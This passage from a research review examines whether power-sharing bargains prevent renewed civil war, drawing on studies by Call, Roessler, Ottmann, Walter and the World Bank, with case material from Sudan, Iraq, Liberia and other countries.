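The estimates for comprehensive agreements are fairly precise in the two longer windows. Those for all agreements are weaker and, in the six-month window, indistinguishable from zero. The 2024 journal version of *Building bridges to peace* reports the same pattern of an immediate fall that grows over time.

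It is less certain that comprehensive agreements work better than partial ones. Mueller and Rauh did not estimate the effect of partial agreements alone, and their "all agreements" category includes the comprehensive ones. In the 12-month window, the estimates for all agreements and for comprehensive agreements differ by about six points, but each has a standard error of about five, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A real difference is still plausible, because many partial agreements are steps in a negotiation that nobody expects to last. In an earlier version of the paper, Mueller and Rauh (2022) found that new agreements had replaced more than half of all power-sharing agreements within ten months, whereas nearly 90 per cent of comprehensive ones were still in place.

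Several checks support the main result. The estimated effects shrank when Mueller and Rauh chose the comparison cases at random, as expected if agreements tend to come where violence is worst. Controlling for peacekeepers, whose numbers rose sharply after comprehensive agreements, barely changed the estimates. A forecasting model that also used millions of news articles still predicted more violence than occurred just before agreements, so the fall in violence was not obvious from public information.

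Matching on past violence cannot show whether leaders had already decided to stop fighting. If a rebel army has run out of money or lost its foreign backer, its commanders may sign because they can't keep fighting, and violence would have fallen anyway. News reports might not reveal this before the agreement. The estimates also combine the agreement's effect with that of any aid or outside pressure that arrived in the same month. They cover at most 18 months, which is too short to show whether a bargain will survive changes in its partners' strength.

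In the 2022 version, which takes a longer view, only about 30 per cent of the countries with a comprehensive agreement still had any violence after ten years, compared with about 80 per cent at the start. This is weak evidence that the agreements reduced violence, because the comparison is by how long agreements lasted, so those that collapsed early drop out.

### Promises kept and broken

Studies of agreement texts count broken promises along with kept ones. Bormann, Cederman and colleagues (2019), in *Power Sharing*, studied both formal rules and behaviour, and found that the rules affect peace through the power sharing they bring about in practice. Wucherpfennig also notes that leaders often share power without any formal agreement, so a list of texts misses some bargains.

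Jarstad and Nilsson (2008) found that peace was more likely to last where the parties had carried out military and territorial provisions, but that carrying out political ones made no clear difference. They argue that merging armies or giving up territory is a large sacrifice, so it shows that a leader means to keep the deal, whereas giving up a cabinet seat is a small one. Joshi and Quinn (2017) used the Peace Accords Matrix and found that peace lasted longer where the parties had carried out more of the accord as a whole. Ottmann, in *Peace for our time*, used the Power-Sharing Event Dataset to study violence by groups outside the agreements.

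These studies measure something closer to what former enemies care about, but they have a selection problem of their own. If war resumes in the second year, the parties will never carry out the reforms planned for the third. Unimplemented agreements would then fail more often even if implementation had no effect. Yearly records help researchers compare progress in one year with fighting in the next. But researchers still cannot rule out that a government stops carrying out an agreement because it already expects a war, or because it has grown strong enough to ignore its partner. The samples are also small, and comprehensive accords have already passed the stage at which many talks fail.

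Studies of promised power-sharing cover more agreements, but studies of its implementation are more relevant to whether a bargain is working. Neither kind of study has found a source of variation in power-sharing that is clearly unrelated to the prospects for peace.

### What counts as a new war

The results also depend on how researchers define renewed war. Suppose a country has 1,200, 400, 10, 8, 60, 15, 900 and 1,500 battle deaths in eight successive years. If 25 deaths in a year count as war and one quiet year ends it, war returns twice, in the fifth and seventh years. If two quiet years are needed to end a war, war returns only once, in the fifth year. If the threshold is 1,000 deaths, war returns in the eighth year. If a war ends only after ten quiet years, war never returns, because all the fighting counts as a single war.

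Angola's government and the rebel movement UNITA signed a peace agreement in 1991 and were at war again in 1992. A rule that counts a recurrence only after two years of peace would treat this as one continuous war and miss one of the quickest failures of a bargain. In Mozambique, the government and its former enemy Renamo fought again in 2013 and 2016, but with far fewer deaths than before their 1992 agreement. That agreement counts as a failure only if the threshold for deaths is low. Gromes's threshold of 1,000 deaths leaves out smaller conflicts, whose bargains may differ.

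A longer observation period also raises the measured rate of return to conflict. In Wucherpfennig's data, 21 of 108 ethnic groups, or 19 per cent, returned to conflict within five years, and about a quarter did so within ten. But requiring ten years of observation excludes the most recent wars.

Using a different credible list of civil wars can change a study's conclusions. Graham, Miller and Strøm found that after civil wars, inclusive power-sharing helped democracies survive, while dispersive power-sharing made them more likely to break down. When Sambanis repeated the analysis with a different list of wars, the estimates changed drastically. He also found substantial support for the claim that regional autonomy reduces the risk of renewed war. The original result is therefore a weak reason for negotiators to deny a region self-government.

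## Political exclusion as a cause of renewed war

A peace deal often gives former rebel leaders posts in the government or the army. Leaders who later lose these posts usually keep the loyalty of people who fought under them, and some go back to war. Sudan's first civil war ended in 1972 with an agreement that gave the south its own regional government and absorbed about 6,000 former rebels into the army. In 1983 President Jaafar Nimeiri tried to move southern troops to the north, and a battalion at Bor mutinied. A few weeks later Nimeiri broke up the southern government. The mutineers and other southern deserters formed a new rebel army, and the second war lasted until 2005.

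### From a lost post to a new rebellion

A minister can give jobs to followers, and an officer can protect his own community. Castillejo (2014) argues in *Promoting inclusion in political settlements* that a leader's standing often depends on passing resources on to supporters. A leader who loses access to the state may therefore lose followers too, which gives him a reason to rebel while he can still raise a force. Castillejo also cites research by the economist Frances Stewart suggesting that political exclusion pushes leaders to rebel, while economic exclusion leads ordinary people to join them.

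In a country with strong courts, a dismissed minister or officer could challenge the dismissal without going to war. Jones, Elgin-Cossart and Esberg, in *Pathways Out of Fragility*, describe an inclusive settlement as a partial substitute for such institutions, because it gives each group some confidence that it can protect its interests. A group that loses its place in the settlement has the same reasons to fight as before the war.

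An excluded group needs the means to fight as well as a motive. In Wucherpfennig's model, the weakest groups keep the peace even without a share of power, and the Lebanese Forces were nearly that weak when the government banned the party in 1994. They had given up their heavy weapons and Syria had thousands of troops in Lebanon, so the ban did not restart the war.

### Charles Call's fifteen recurrences

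The political scientist Charles Call, in *Why Peace Fails*, makes the most detailed argument that exclusion causes renewed war. He studied 15 cases in Africa, Asia, the Caucasus and Latin America in which a country fell back into civil war after seeming to emerge from it, covering Liberia in depth and the other 14 more briefly. He also ran a statistical analysis and compared the recurrences with 27 civil wars that had not resumed.

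As Jones and colleagues explain, Call defines exclusion by whether former enemies can compete in elections or hold appointed state posts. Neglect of a group's home region would not count by itself. He gives particular weight to army and police posts because they affect whether a group feels safe. He judges the government's behaviour against what the former warring parties had come to expect from the peace agreement, later promises and the government's early conduct, not against a minimum number of posts. Dismissing a faction's officers can therefore count as exclusion even if the agreement did not mention them.

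Call concluded that exclusionary behaviour was the most important cause in 11 of the 15 cases:

| Call's explanation | Cases |
|---|---|
| The government violated former enemies' expectations of inclusion | Liberia, Sudan, Chechnya, South Ossetia, Tibet, Central African Republic, Haiti, East Timor, Zimbabwe |
| Chronic exclusion | Burundi, Rwanda |
| Cases that do not fit the argument | Lebanon, Mali, Nicaragua, Peru |

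Lebanon and Mali had power-sharing, but it failed. Call attributes Nicaragua's second war mainly to outside forces, and for Peru he cites the coca trade as well as exclusion.

Liberia's first civil war began on 24 December 1989, when Charles Taylor's rebels attacked from Côte d'Ivoire. Kieh's *Peace agreements and the termination of civil wars* dates its end to 1996. Taylor won the presidency the following year. He dismissed many soldiers from the Krahn ethnic group, which had dominated the old army, and filled the security forces with his own former fighters. In 1999, members of several defeated factions formed a new rebel movement, which helped force him from power in 2003. Guinea gave the rebels weapons and a base, but Taylor's treatment of his rivals helps explain why so many experienced fighters were willing to join.

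Burundi and Rwanda are different because war could resume there without anyone breaking a recent promise. Hutu leaders took control of Rwanda around independence and shut out the Tutsi minority, many of whom fled. In 1990 a movement led by Tutsi refugees and their children invaded from Uganda. Exclusion helps explain why they fought, but it had already lasted three decades, so it doesn't explain why they attacked in 1990.

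A broken promise is easier to connect to a particular war because its date is known. But a shift in power or a fear of attack may cause both the broken promise and the war. A ruler may remove a partner to prevent a coup, for example, and Zimbabwe's government dismissed the ZAPU leader Joshua Nkomo over hidden weapons.

Call's definition of exclusion is also broad. Four of the nine broken promises concerned regional autonomy. The 1996 ceasefire, for example, left Chechnya effectively independent, and war resumed in 1999 after militants based there invaded neighbouring Dagestan. One could reasonably call this a conflict over secession rather than exclusion from a shared government. Even without the four territorial cases, exclusion would be the main cause in seven of the remaining 11.

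Governments seriously excluded former enemies in 11 of Call's 15 cases of renewed war, but whether exclusion makes war more likely also depends on how often they did so where peace lasted. If 20 of his 27 lasting peaces had also involved serious exclusion, war would have returned in 35 per cent of the cases with exclusion and 36 per cent of those without it. If only five had involved it, the rates would be 69 and 15 per cent. Call found that inclusion was strongly correlated with lasting peace, which is closer to the second example, but he knew how each case had ended when he judged how inclusive it was.

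### Iraq after 2003

In Iraq, whether exclusion or war came first depends on what counts as exclusion. Sunni Arabs, a minority, held most senior posts under Saddam Hussein. In May 2003, weeks after an American-led invasion overthrew him, the occupation authority barred senior members of his Baath party from public jobs and dissolved the army. Several hundred thousand men lost their positions, and many had access to weapons. A Sunni insurgency had begun by mid-2003.

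*Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025) nevertheless classes Iraq as a case in which war led to exclusion. It dates the first signs of Sunni exclusion to late 2004, when the main Sunni Arab party left the cabinet over the assault on Falluja and called for a boycott of the 2005 election. It also notes that many insurgents were fighting the foreign occupation and that some feared future Shia domination. But dissolving the army, which happened before the insurgency, would probably count as exclusion under Call's broader definition.

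A clearer example of a broken promise came in later years. From 2006, many Sunni tribal leaders turned against the jihadist group al-Qaeda in Iraq, and the United States paid about 100,000 of their men to help fight it. Violence fell sharply. The government of Nouri al-Maliki, a Shia, promised to take about a fifth of these men into the security forces and find civilian jobs for the rest. By mid-2010 it had offered jobs to fewer than half of them, and much of the work was temporary or menial.

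After the 2010 election, Maliki stayed in office through a deal with the bloc that most Sunni voters had supported. He promised its leader, Ayad Allawi, a new council with a say over security policy, but the council never came into being. In December 2011, a day after the last American troops left, the authorities issued an arrest warrant for the Sunni vice-president, Tariq al-Hashimi. A year later, they arrested bodyguards of the Sunni finance minister, which set off months of protests. Security forces killed dozens of people when they stormed a protest camp at Hawija in April 2013. In 2014 Islamic State, the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq, captured Falluja and Mosul.

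Maliki's treatment of Sunni leaders probably made it easier for Islamic State to take these cities. But Islamic State had never joined the bargain, and the war in Syria had given it territory and recruits. Some of the tribal fighters the government had let down joined Islamic State, while many others fought it. Exclusion may have weakened the government's hold on Sunni areas more than it turned former partners into rebels. Fighting had also continued at a lower level throughout, so a dataset with a threshold of 25 deaths a year would count one long war instead of a recurrence.

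### Ethnic groups that lose power

*Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min, 2010) analyses the Ethnic Power Relations data for 1946 to 2005. It finds that a group was more likely to fight the government the more its representatives were excluded from state power, especially if it had recently lost power. The risk also rose with the group's capacity to mobilise and its experience of past conflict.

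These findings fit the idea that rebellion needs both motive and means. A group that has just lost power may still have officers, former officials and foreign contacts who can organise a revolt. Cederman and colleagues argue that the motive is partly material and partly symbolic. Where officials favour their own ethnic group, losing power can mean fewer government jobs and less chance of a fair trial, as well as the humiliation of being ruled by others.

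Earlier studies disagreed about whether political discrimination leads to rebellion, and one found that it was associated with less conflict. Many of them used the Minorities at Risk dataset, which largely left out groups in power. Cederman and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the disagreement, because it is hard to measure the effect of exclusion without comparing excluded groups with included ones.

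Their results cover first wars as well as renewed ones, so they support Call's argument only indirectly. They also don't show that including everyone is safe. In a companion study comparing whole countries, Wimmer, Cederman and Min (2009) found that rebellions were more likely where the state excluded large parts of the population, but that violent infighting was more likely where many elites shared power.

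### Which came first, exclusion or war?

Exclusion and war could be correlated because governments exclude the groups they are already fighting. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* examines this possibility through the history of 15 excluded ethnic groups whose rebel organisations fought in major civil wars between 1991 and 2021. All 15 first took up arms after 1990. A case fit the theory only if members of the group had protested or made demands about their exclusion before the war and the government had failed to meet those demands consistently.

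In six of the nine cases that fitted, the government made no real concessions and used violence against the group as a whole. Nepal's police, for example, launched an operation against left-wing radicals in Indigenous districts in November 1995. Random arrests, torture and killings turned many local people against the state, and support for the Maoist rebels grew before they began their war in 1996. The other five groups were the Albanians in Kosovo, the Armenians in Azerbaijan, the Fur in Sudan, the Banyamulenge Tutsi in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo) and the Murle in South Sudan.

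In the remaining three cases that fitted, the Abkhazians in Georgia, the Chechens in Russia and the Serbs in Bosnia, governments alternated between concessions and force. Georgia rejected Abkhazia's declaration of independence in 1990 but then agreed to give the Abkhazians most of the seats in the regional parliament, although they were less than a fifth of the region's population. The deal collapsed amid political turmoil in Georgia, and Georgian troops invaded in August 1992. The concessions had helped the Abkhazians to organise but had not resolved their demands.

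The other six cases did not fit because armed conflict came before exclusion. Three were in Afghanistan, where war was already under way when Pashtuns lost power to the rival forces that took Kabul in 1992, and when Tajiks and Uzbeks lost it to the Taliban, who captured the city in 1996. In Congo-Brazzaville, the Lari/Bakongo were part of the government until their side lost a battle for the capital in 1997, and many of its militiamen went on fighting as rebels. Rwanda's Hutu army fled to Zaire after its defeat in 1994 and began raiding across the border within three months. The sixth group was Sunni Arabs in Iraq.

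Exclusion may still have prolonged some of these wars. Afghanistan's Tajik and Uzbek commanders, for example, had more reason to keep fighting after they lost Kabul. When the researchers reran an earlier statistical model without the ambiguous cases, the link between exclusion and war weakened slightly but remained significant. Because they did not study excluded groups that stayed peaceful, they could not estimate how much each kind of government response raises the risk of war.

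The study also left out recurrences of earlier wars, because past fighting makes it harder to tell whether exclusion or conflict came first. Call studied these recurrences. War came before exclusion in six of 15 cases chosen to avoid this problem, and it may do so at least as often in recurrences, because a government that has just fought a group has an obvious reason to keep the group's leaders out of the army.

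### The size of the governing coalition

Mason and the political scientist Madhav Joshi put less weight on grievance and more on what each faction would lose by fighting. They argue that how a war ends, and any power-sharing that follows, determine how many former opponents are in the governing coalition. Those inside it risk losing their share of power if war returns, while those outside have little to lose. A settlement that broadens the coalition should therefore help peace last. They tested this on periods of peace after civil wars between 1946 and 2005.

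Suppose a faction has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of the country's income. Fighting is worth 24 per cent of the original income to the faction (30 per cent of the remaining 80 per cent), so it would keep the peace in return for 25 per cent but fight if it got nothing. If the government had to divide the income equally among five partners, each would get only 20 per cent, and a faction with the same chance of winning would fight. A broader coalition therefore helps only if each partner's share is worth more than it could expect to gain by fighting.

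### Accountable institutions as a rival explanation

Call argues that political exclusion matters much more than poverty, natural resources or state weakness as a cause of renewed war. Barbara Walter instead argued, in *Does Conflict Beget Conflict?* (2004), that renewed war depends more on whether ordinary people currently have a reason to enlist than on how the last war was fought. She later argued that it also depends on whether institutions can hold leaders to their promises. If courts and voters can punish a government for breaking a deal, former rebels don't need to keep a militia to protect themselves.

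Her later study covered 77 periods of peace between 1945 and 2009, of which 24 ended in renewed war between the same opponents over the same issue. Countries with a written constitution had about a tenth of the risk of renewed war each year that countries without one had. The risk was also far lower where more of the population voted. Governance had improved in about 61 per cent of the periods of peace that lasted, but in about a quarter of those that ended in war. Income per head, ethnic diversity and press freedom had no clear connection with renewed war.

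The estimates are based on few renewed wars and many explanatory variables, so their exact size is unreliable. A written constitution is also a crude measure of whether courts restrain a government, because many dictatorships have one. More importantly, Walter's main analysis controlled for ethnic diversity but not for whether particular groups were excluded from power, so it did not directly test whether institutions matter more than exclusion. In an alternative analysis, power-sharing was also associated with a lower risk of renewed war.

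The two explanations overlap. High turnout may partly reflect the inclusion of former opponents, and a promised cabinet post is more secure if the president cannot ignore the constitution. But they can also conflict, because accountability to voters can make it harder to include a minority. Walter gives the example of the Philippines, a fairly accountable country that has had repeated wars because its legislature, which answers to a large Catholic majority, has blocked major concessions to Muslim groups.

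### Poverty and weak states

Poverty may still matter despite Walter's result for income. Most of the countries in her data were already poor enough to have had a civil war, so comparing their incomes may reveal little. Infant mortality and life expectancy came closer to a significant connection with renewed war. Jones and colleagues also describe work by the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force that compared 117 political crises, including civil wars, with similar cases where no crisis followed. Its model accounted for over 80 per cent of the crises with four factors: the type of regime, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and state discrimination against minorities.

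State weakness is a stronger rival explanation for renewed war. Fearon found that weak finances, administration and armed forces predicted the start of civil wars better than ethnic inclusion or political grievances did, though Jones and colleagues warn that the data were poor. The 2025 case studies suggest how weakness and exclusion may combine to cause war. In seven of the nine cases that fitted the theory, the state had relatively little coercive capacity. Nepal's police lacked the training and local information to identify the rebels, so they attacked whole communities. A stronger state might have excluded the same groups without provoking a war, or made concessions that those groups could trust.

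### Recognising exclusion before war resumes

Former rebels have a reason to claim that the government excluded them, and a researcher who knows that war resumed can usually find an earlier dismissal or broken promise. Call's method is particularly open to this problem because it relies on what the warring parties expected and how they saw the government's behaviour. If a dismissed minister accepts his loss quietly, there may be little record that he felt cheated. Annual records of who holds office reduce the problem but do not remove it. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* reports that in several cases earlier low-level violence seems to have influenced which groups experts classed as excluded.

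Predictions test the argument that exclusion causes renewed war more fairly than explanations made after the fact. In 2014 Castillejo considered a return to war in Sri Lanka highly possible because the government had not included Tamils and other minorities after its victory in 2009, and also doubted that Rwanda's narrow settlement could last without broader inclusion. Ten years later, neither country had returned to full-scale civil war. Two cases cannot refute the argument, and in both the winners had destroyed the losing side's ability to hold territory inside the country, which may explain why full-scale war did not resume.

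## The risks of including rivals: coups and new rebellions

Rulers often exclude the people most able to start a war against them. The political scientist Philip Roessler argues that they do this because they fear a coup more than a rebellion. A general who shares power already has soldiers in the capital and could seize the government overnight. If he were excluded, he would have to raise an army, usually in a distant region, and fight his way to the capital.

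Suppose a powerful partner has a 10 per cent chance each year of attempting a coup, and half of these attempts succeed. If the ruler dismisses him, he has a 30 per cent chance each year of starting a rebellion, but only one rebellion in ten reaches the capital. The ruler's yearly chance of losing power is then 5 per cent if he keeps the partner and 3 per cent if he dismisses him. A ruler who cares mainly about staying in office will dismiss the partner, even though this makes violence three times as likely, with most of the victims living far from the capital.

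Partners who want to keep the peace may still fight, because neither can prove that he won't strike first. Each places relatives and loyal officers in the security services to protect himself, which looks to the other like preparation for a coup. In a note on Roessler's 2016 book, the research institute PRIO describes the result as a trap in which including other groups lowers the risk of civil war but raises the risk of a coup. Roessler argues in his doctoral dissertation, *Risking War*, that a ruler who has just survived a coup attempt can't tell loyal officials from traitors, so he may purge everyone from a suspect group.

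### Testing the trade-off in Africa

In *The Enemy Within*, Roessler (2011) combined the Ethnic Power Relations data with his own records of the ethnicity of people who had plotted coups and rebellions in sub-Saharan Africa. He found that excluding an ethnic group from government replaced the risk of a coup with the risk of civil war. Rulers were significantly more likely to exclude the groups of allies who had helped them take power than other groups in the government. In the first three years after a purge, these former allies and members of their ethnic groups were 16 times more likely to rebel than when they had been at the top of the regime.

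Even so, most purges may not lead to war. If a group at the top had a 0.5 per cent chance of rebelling in any year, 16 times that would be 8 per cent. The comparison also exaggerates how peaceful the allies were before the purge, because allies who wanted to overthrow the ruler would normally attempt a coup rather than a rebellion. The selection problem applies here too, because rulers may purge allies who are already planning to attack.

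Roessler studied Sudan's war in Darfur most closely, conducting hundreds of interviews over more than 14 months in 2005 and 2006. Omar al-Bashir, an army officer, had taken power in 1989 with the help of an Islamist movement led by Hassan al-Turabi. By 1999 Turabi was speaker of parliament and supported constitutional changes that would have reduced the president's powers. Bashir dissolved parliament that December and soon forced Turabi out of the ruling party's leadership. Many of Turabi's followers came from Darfur, in the west, and the government now treated them as suspects. One of them, Khalil Ibrahim, founded the Justice and Equality Movement, one of the two main rebel groups in the war that began in 2003.

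The exchange worked for Bashir for a long time. Ibrahim's fighters reached the outskirts of the capital only once, in 2008, and the army drove them back. Bashir stayed in power until 2019, when his own generals removed him. But the split between Bashir and Turabi explains the origins of Ibrahim's group better than those of the other rebel group, the Sudan Liberation Army. That group grew partly out of village defence groups that were already fighting Arab militias over land before the split.

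### When both sides can threaten the capital

A ruler has more reason to share power with a stronger rival. If one rebellion in three would reach the capital, dismissing the partner in the earlier example would give the ruler a 10 per cent chance of losing power each year, twice the risk of keeping him. But the partner must also have a reason not to seize sole power. If the ruler's own group could not fight back after a coup, the partner might be much more tempted to stage one. If the chance of his attempting a coup rose above 20 per cent a year, the ruler would again do better to dismiss him.

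Roessler and Ohls (2018), in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States*, therefore argue that power-sharing is self-enforcing only if each side could credibly threaten to recapture the state after losing its place in government. The top left cell of this table shows their claim, and the other three cells follow from the same reasoning.

| | Rival could retake the capital | Rival could not retake it |
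|---|---|---|
| **Ruler's group could retake the capital** | The ruler shares power and accepts some risk of a coup | The ruler excludes the rival and accepts some risk of a distant rebellion |
| **Ruler's group could not retake it** | Neither choice is safe: the rival could seize power from inside or attack from outside | The ruler excludes the rival, because whoever holds the capital can probably keep it |

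This account can hold even without strong courts or foreign mediators. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that where institutions are weak, the partner's ability to use force may be the only thing that makes the ruler's promise credible.

Roessler's 2016 book tests the idea in 35 countries. Bleck (2020) reports in *Philip Roessler. Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa* that power-sharing was more common where both sides were strong, and that there were fewer rebellions but a higher risk of coups. In Wucherpfennig's model, governments exclude the strongest rivals, whereas Roessler and Ohls expect the ruling group's strength to restrain such rivals.

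Rivals may go to war even when both are strong, as happened in South Sudan. President Salva Kiir and his deputy, Riek Machar, both had large armed followings. Kiir dismissed Machar in July 2013, and that December their supporters began fighting in the capital. When two leaders can threaten each other, sharing power may be the better choice for both, but either can misjudge the other, and war between strong rivals is especially destructive.

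### Rebels who want the same reward

Mehler and Tull (2005), in *The hidden costs of power-sharing*, argue that a bargain can also encourage people outside it to take up arms. By their account, Western governments in the 1990s did little about rigged elections in Africa but pressed governments there to give ministries to any rebel movement strong enough to matter. Ambitious politicians could see that they had little chance of gaining power through peaceful opposition but might get a cabinet post by rebelling.

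Their main case is the Rassemblement congolais pour la démocratie (RCD), which began a rebellion in the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 1998. President Laurent Kabila had just expelled the Rwandan officers who had helped him take power the year before, another break-up of the kind Roessler describes. Nearly all the RCD's leaders had held senior posts under Kabila or his predecessor, Mobutu Sese Seko, and they fought with Rwanda's support to get back into government. A deal in December 2002 gave the RCD one of the country's four vice-presidencies.

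The RCD is weak evidence that offers of power-sharing start wars, because, as Mehler and Tull note, it had at first hoped for outright victory. Their argument better fits what happened after a 1999 ceasefire agreement promised talks on a new political order in which all participants would have equal status. The RCD then began to split, and leaders of the new factions expected seats of their own. In Chad, the rebel leader Moïse Ketté gained ministerial rank and later founded another rebel movement. A mutiny can serve the same purpose, as it did for commanders in South Sudan who wanted better pay.

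Mehler and Tull present their argument as a hypothesis, and African peace deals alone can hardly test it. In *The Local Arena of Power Sharing*, they report that 18 of the 19 peace accords signed in Africa between 1999 and 2008 included power-sharing with rebels, which leaves almost no accords without it for comparison. They propose that mediators refuse seats to armed groups that prey on civilians. This would reduce the reward for violence but also leave some dangerous commanders outside the deal.

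### Violence by outsiders after 65 agreements

Ottmann partly tested this by studying 65 peace agreements signed in 29 African and Asian countries between 1989 and 2006. He counted monthly deaths in fighting between the signatories and armed groups that had not signed. He followed each agreement for up to five years, stopping early if the signatories went back to war with each other, which happened in about half the cases.

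Ottmann distinguishes personal power-sharing, which gives rebel leaders ministries, from structural power-sharing, which changes the rules through regional autonomy, reserved seats in parliament or proportional representation. He expected ministries to reduce violence by groups outside the deal because a minister can use state money to pay his fighters and reward his supporters, which makes it harder for anyone else to recruit them. Structural changes spread power more widely and leave the signatories with less money to pay fighters and reward supporters.

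His estimates fit both expectations:

| Ministries held by former rebels | Predicted deaths a month | Structural arrangements | Predicted deaths a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| 2 | 19 | 1 | 30 |
| 6 | 10 | 2 | 76 |
| 21 | 1 | 3 | 207 |

The figures at the bottom of the table are the least reliable, because few agreements involved so many ministries or more than one structural arrangement. The general pattern is more reliable, and it held when Ottmann compared different months after the same agreement, which removes the effect of country characteristics that stay constant. In that comparison, each extra ministry was associated with about 9 per cent fewer deaths, and each extra structural arrangement with about 54 per cent more. Allowing for peacekeepers and elections did not change the main results.

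These results count against Mehler and Tull's claim in its simplest form, that giving rebels ministries leads to more fighting with other rebels in the same country. But their claim also covers politicians in neighbouring countries, and groups that form during negotiations in the hope of a seat, as the RCD's splinters did. Ottmann counts deaths rather than new rebel groups, and starts only once the parties have signed. A deal could therefore attract several new groups and still look successful if the signatories crushed them quickly. His measure also leaves out deliberate massacres of civilians, which a government might carry out while fighting those groups.

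The Philippines illustrates the result for structural arrangements. In 1996 the government made peace with the Moro National Liberation Front, whose leader, Nur Misuari, became governor of an autonomous Muslim region. The region had limited powers and an ineffective administration, and Misuari could not control it. A rival movement, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, went on fighting. This is compatible with Sambanis's finding that autonomy reduces the risk of renewed war, because autonomy may satisfy the rebels who sign an agreement but do little to restrain other groups.

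### Coups after peace agreements

Peace agreements threaten the army as well as the president. Officers may face budget cuts, lose promotions to former enemies or have to serve beside them. *The Perils of Peace* (White 2020) found that coups were much more likely in countries that had recently signed a civil war peace agreement, especially if it required the army to absorb rebels. According to De Bruin's *Power-sharing and the risks of coups in post-conflict settings*, White's work shows that the risk doubled in the year after signing.

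A government that refuses to sign a deal also risks a coup. *Leader culpability and coups during civil war* (Sudduth 2020) cites an estimate that coup attempts are about 82 per cent more likely during a civil war than in peacetime. The two figures come from different comparisons, but they suggest that a government at war may already face much of the coup risk it would face after a deal.

De Bruin describes how power-sharing can provoke coups by government soldiers or by former rebels. In Burundi, a plan to bring Hutus into the largely Tutsi army led soldiers to attempt two coups in 2001, both of which failed. One officer complained that the army would have to throw Tutsis "out into the street". In Guinea-Bissau, a 1998 agreement gave the former rebels half the ministries, but President João Bernardo Vieira delayed disarming his presidential guard. The former rebels, who now had allies in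 the government, overthrew him in 1999.

A coup usually kills far fewer people than a civil war, so a country may gain from a bargain that puts its president in greater danger. But a coup attempt can also start a civil war. In 1993, Burundian officers killed the country's first Hutu president in an attempted coup, setting off a civil war that lasted more than a decade.

### Merged armies and balanced forces

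Merging the two armies could in principle make a bargain safer, because it gives each side soldiers who can resist a seizure of power and gives fighters a wage. Ottmann notes that Sierra Leone's army took in many former fighters, which left fewer experienced recruits for a new rebellion. But he also cites research showing that merged armies are often badly trained and divided into factions, and that discontented soldiers may desert or mutiny. In his own data, merging forces had no clear effect on violence by outsiders. His estimate is compatible with anything from about three quarters fewer deaths to three quarters more.

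White's findings suggest that the plan to merge armies can itself provoke a coup, but the risk may depend heavily on the partners' shared history. *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, a study of African regimes from 1960 to 2017, found that regimes founded by victorious rebels had fewer coups than other authoritarian regimes and more often appointed a defence minister. It argues that commanders who have relied on each other through a long war can trust each other with shares of power. This gives reason to think that some armed partners are less dangerous than others, but it is weaker evidence that merging hostile armies will work, because former enemies have no such history.

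A ruler can also keep several separate forces, such as an army and a presidential guard, so that no single commander controls all the soldiers in the capital. According to Hamilton College's summary of an article by De Bruin, this makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist. But De Bruin warns in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), which covers 110 countries over 50 years, that the strategy is risky and may weaken regimes in the long term. After a civil war, former rebels may see a separate guard as a force meant to be used against them. Vieira's guard was one reason for the coup that removed him.

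Nepal avoided a coup by integrating few Maoist fighters into its army. The 2006 peace agreement provided for them to join, but the army chief publicly refused to take them, and De Bruin reports that the army recruited other soldiers to offset them. Only about 1,400 of more than 19,000 registered fighters joined, and most of the rest took cash. The Maoists could accept this more easily than many rebel movements because they had won the most seats in the 2008 election and no longer depended on their army for a place in government.

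## How inclusive is inclusive enough: the policy doctrine and its tests

A ruler risks a rebellion by excluding a powerful rival and a coup by including him. Mediators therefore need some way to decide which rivals a settlement must include. Since 2011, many aid donors have said that a settlement should be "inclusive enough". The phrase comes from the World Bank, but researchers had already proposed a similar idea to explain why some African states had avoided civil war.

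### Why some African states avoided civil war

In *Do inclusive elite bargains matter?*, Lindemann (2008) counted 24 countries in sub-Saharan Africa that had had a civil war since 1945 and 22 that had not. The region as a whole was poor and ethnically divided, with weak democratic institutions, so the usual explanations for civil war did not separate the two groups well. Low income, for example, is one of the best statistical predictors of civil war, yet Malawi, Tanzania, Zambia, Niger and Burkina Faso had stayed at peace with some of the worst economic records in Africa.

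Lindemann attributed the difference to whether the ruling party gave a broad range of leaders access to state jobs and rents or kept both for a narrow coalition. A deeply divided country could stay peaceful as long as the leaders of each important group had something to lose.

Lindemann offered this as a hypothesis and proposed to test it by comparing a few countries in detail. At least two of the 22 peaceful states have since had wars. Burkina Faso has fought jihadist groups since the mid-2010s, and Cameroon has fought English-speaking separatists since 2017. Their ruling coalitions may have narrowed before the fighting began, but only evidence from before then could show this.

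### The World Bank's advice

The World Bank turned a similar idea into advice in its *World Development Report 2011*. It concluded that most countries moving away from violence had formed "inclusive-enough" coalitions, which brought in enough groups to support change but not necessarily all of them. Some of these coalitions were formal, like Northern Ireland's power-sharing government, but most were informal.

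One of its examples was Timor-Leste. After independence in 2002, the ruling party did little to involve the church, civil society or other domestic groups, and violence broke out in 2006. In 2007, the country's leaders brought independents and members of other parties into the government and gave local businesses a part in reconstruction. The World Bank drew four lessons from cases like this:

- A group may legitimately be left out if the population comes to believe that its abuses have cost it the right to take part. Colombia's government built a coalition of the army, civil service, business and civil society in 2003 but excluded the FARC rebels, whose kidnappings had caused public anger.
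- It is worth including business, labour, women's and other civil society groups that bring legitimacy or money and will press for reform, although political leaders may take some of the decisions without them at first.
- Broad coalitions can make government less efficient. Cabinets in rich, peaceful countries generally have 15 to 20 members, and those formed to keep the peace are often larger.
- Membership can change. Sierra Leone's government brought the rebel Revolutionary United Front (RUF) into a peace deal in 1999 and repudiated the arrangement in 2000, after repeated abuses.

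Bruce Jones of New York University, one of the report's three main drafters, told Gilman in *Violence, Development, and the Making of the World Development Report 2011* that the Bank's board had received the report well but was not necessarily adopting it as a framework. Other donors were already moving in the same direction. The British aid ministry warned in its 2010 guidance that settlements that excluded people were more likely to lead to instability.

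### The claim that only inclusive settlements lasted

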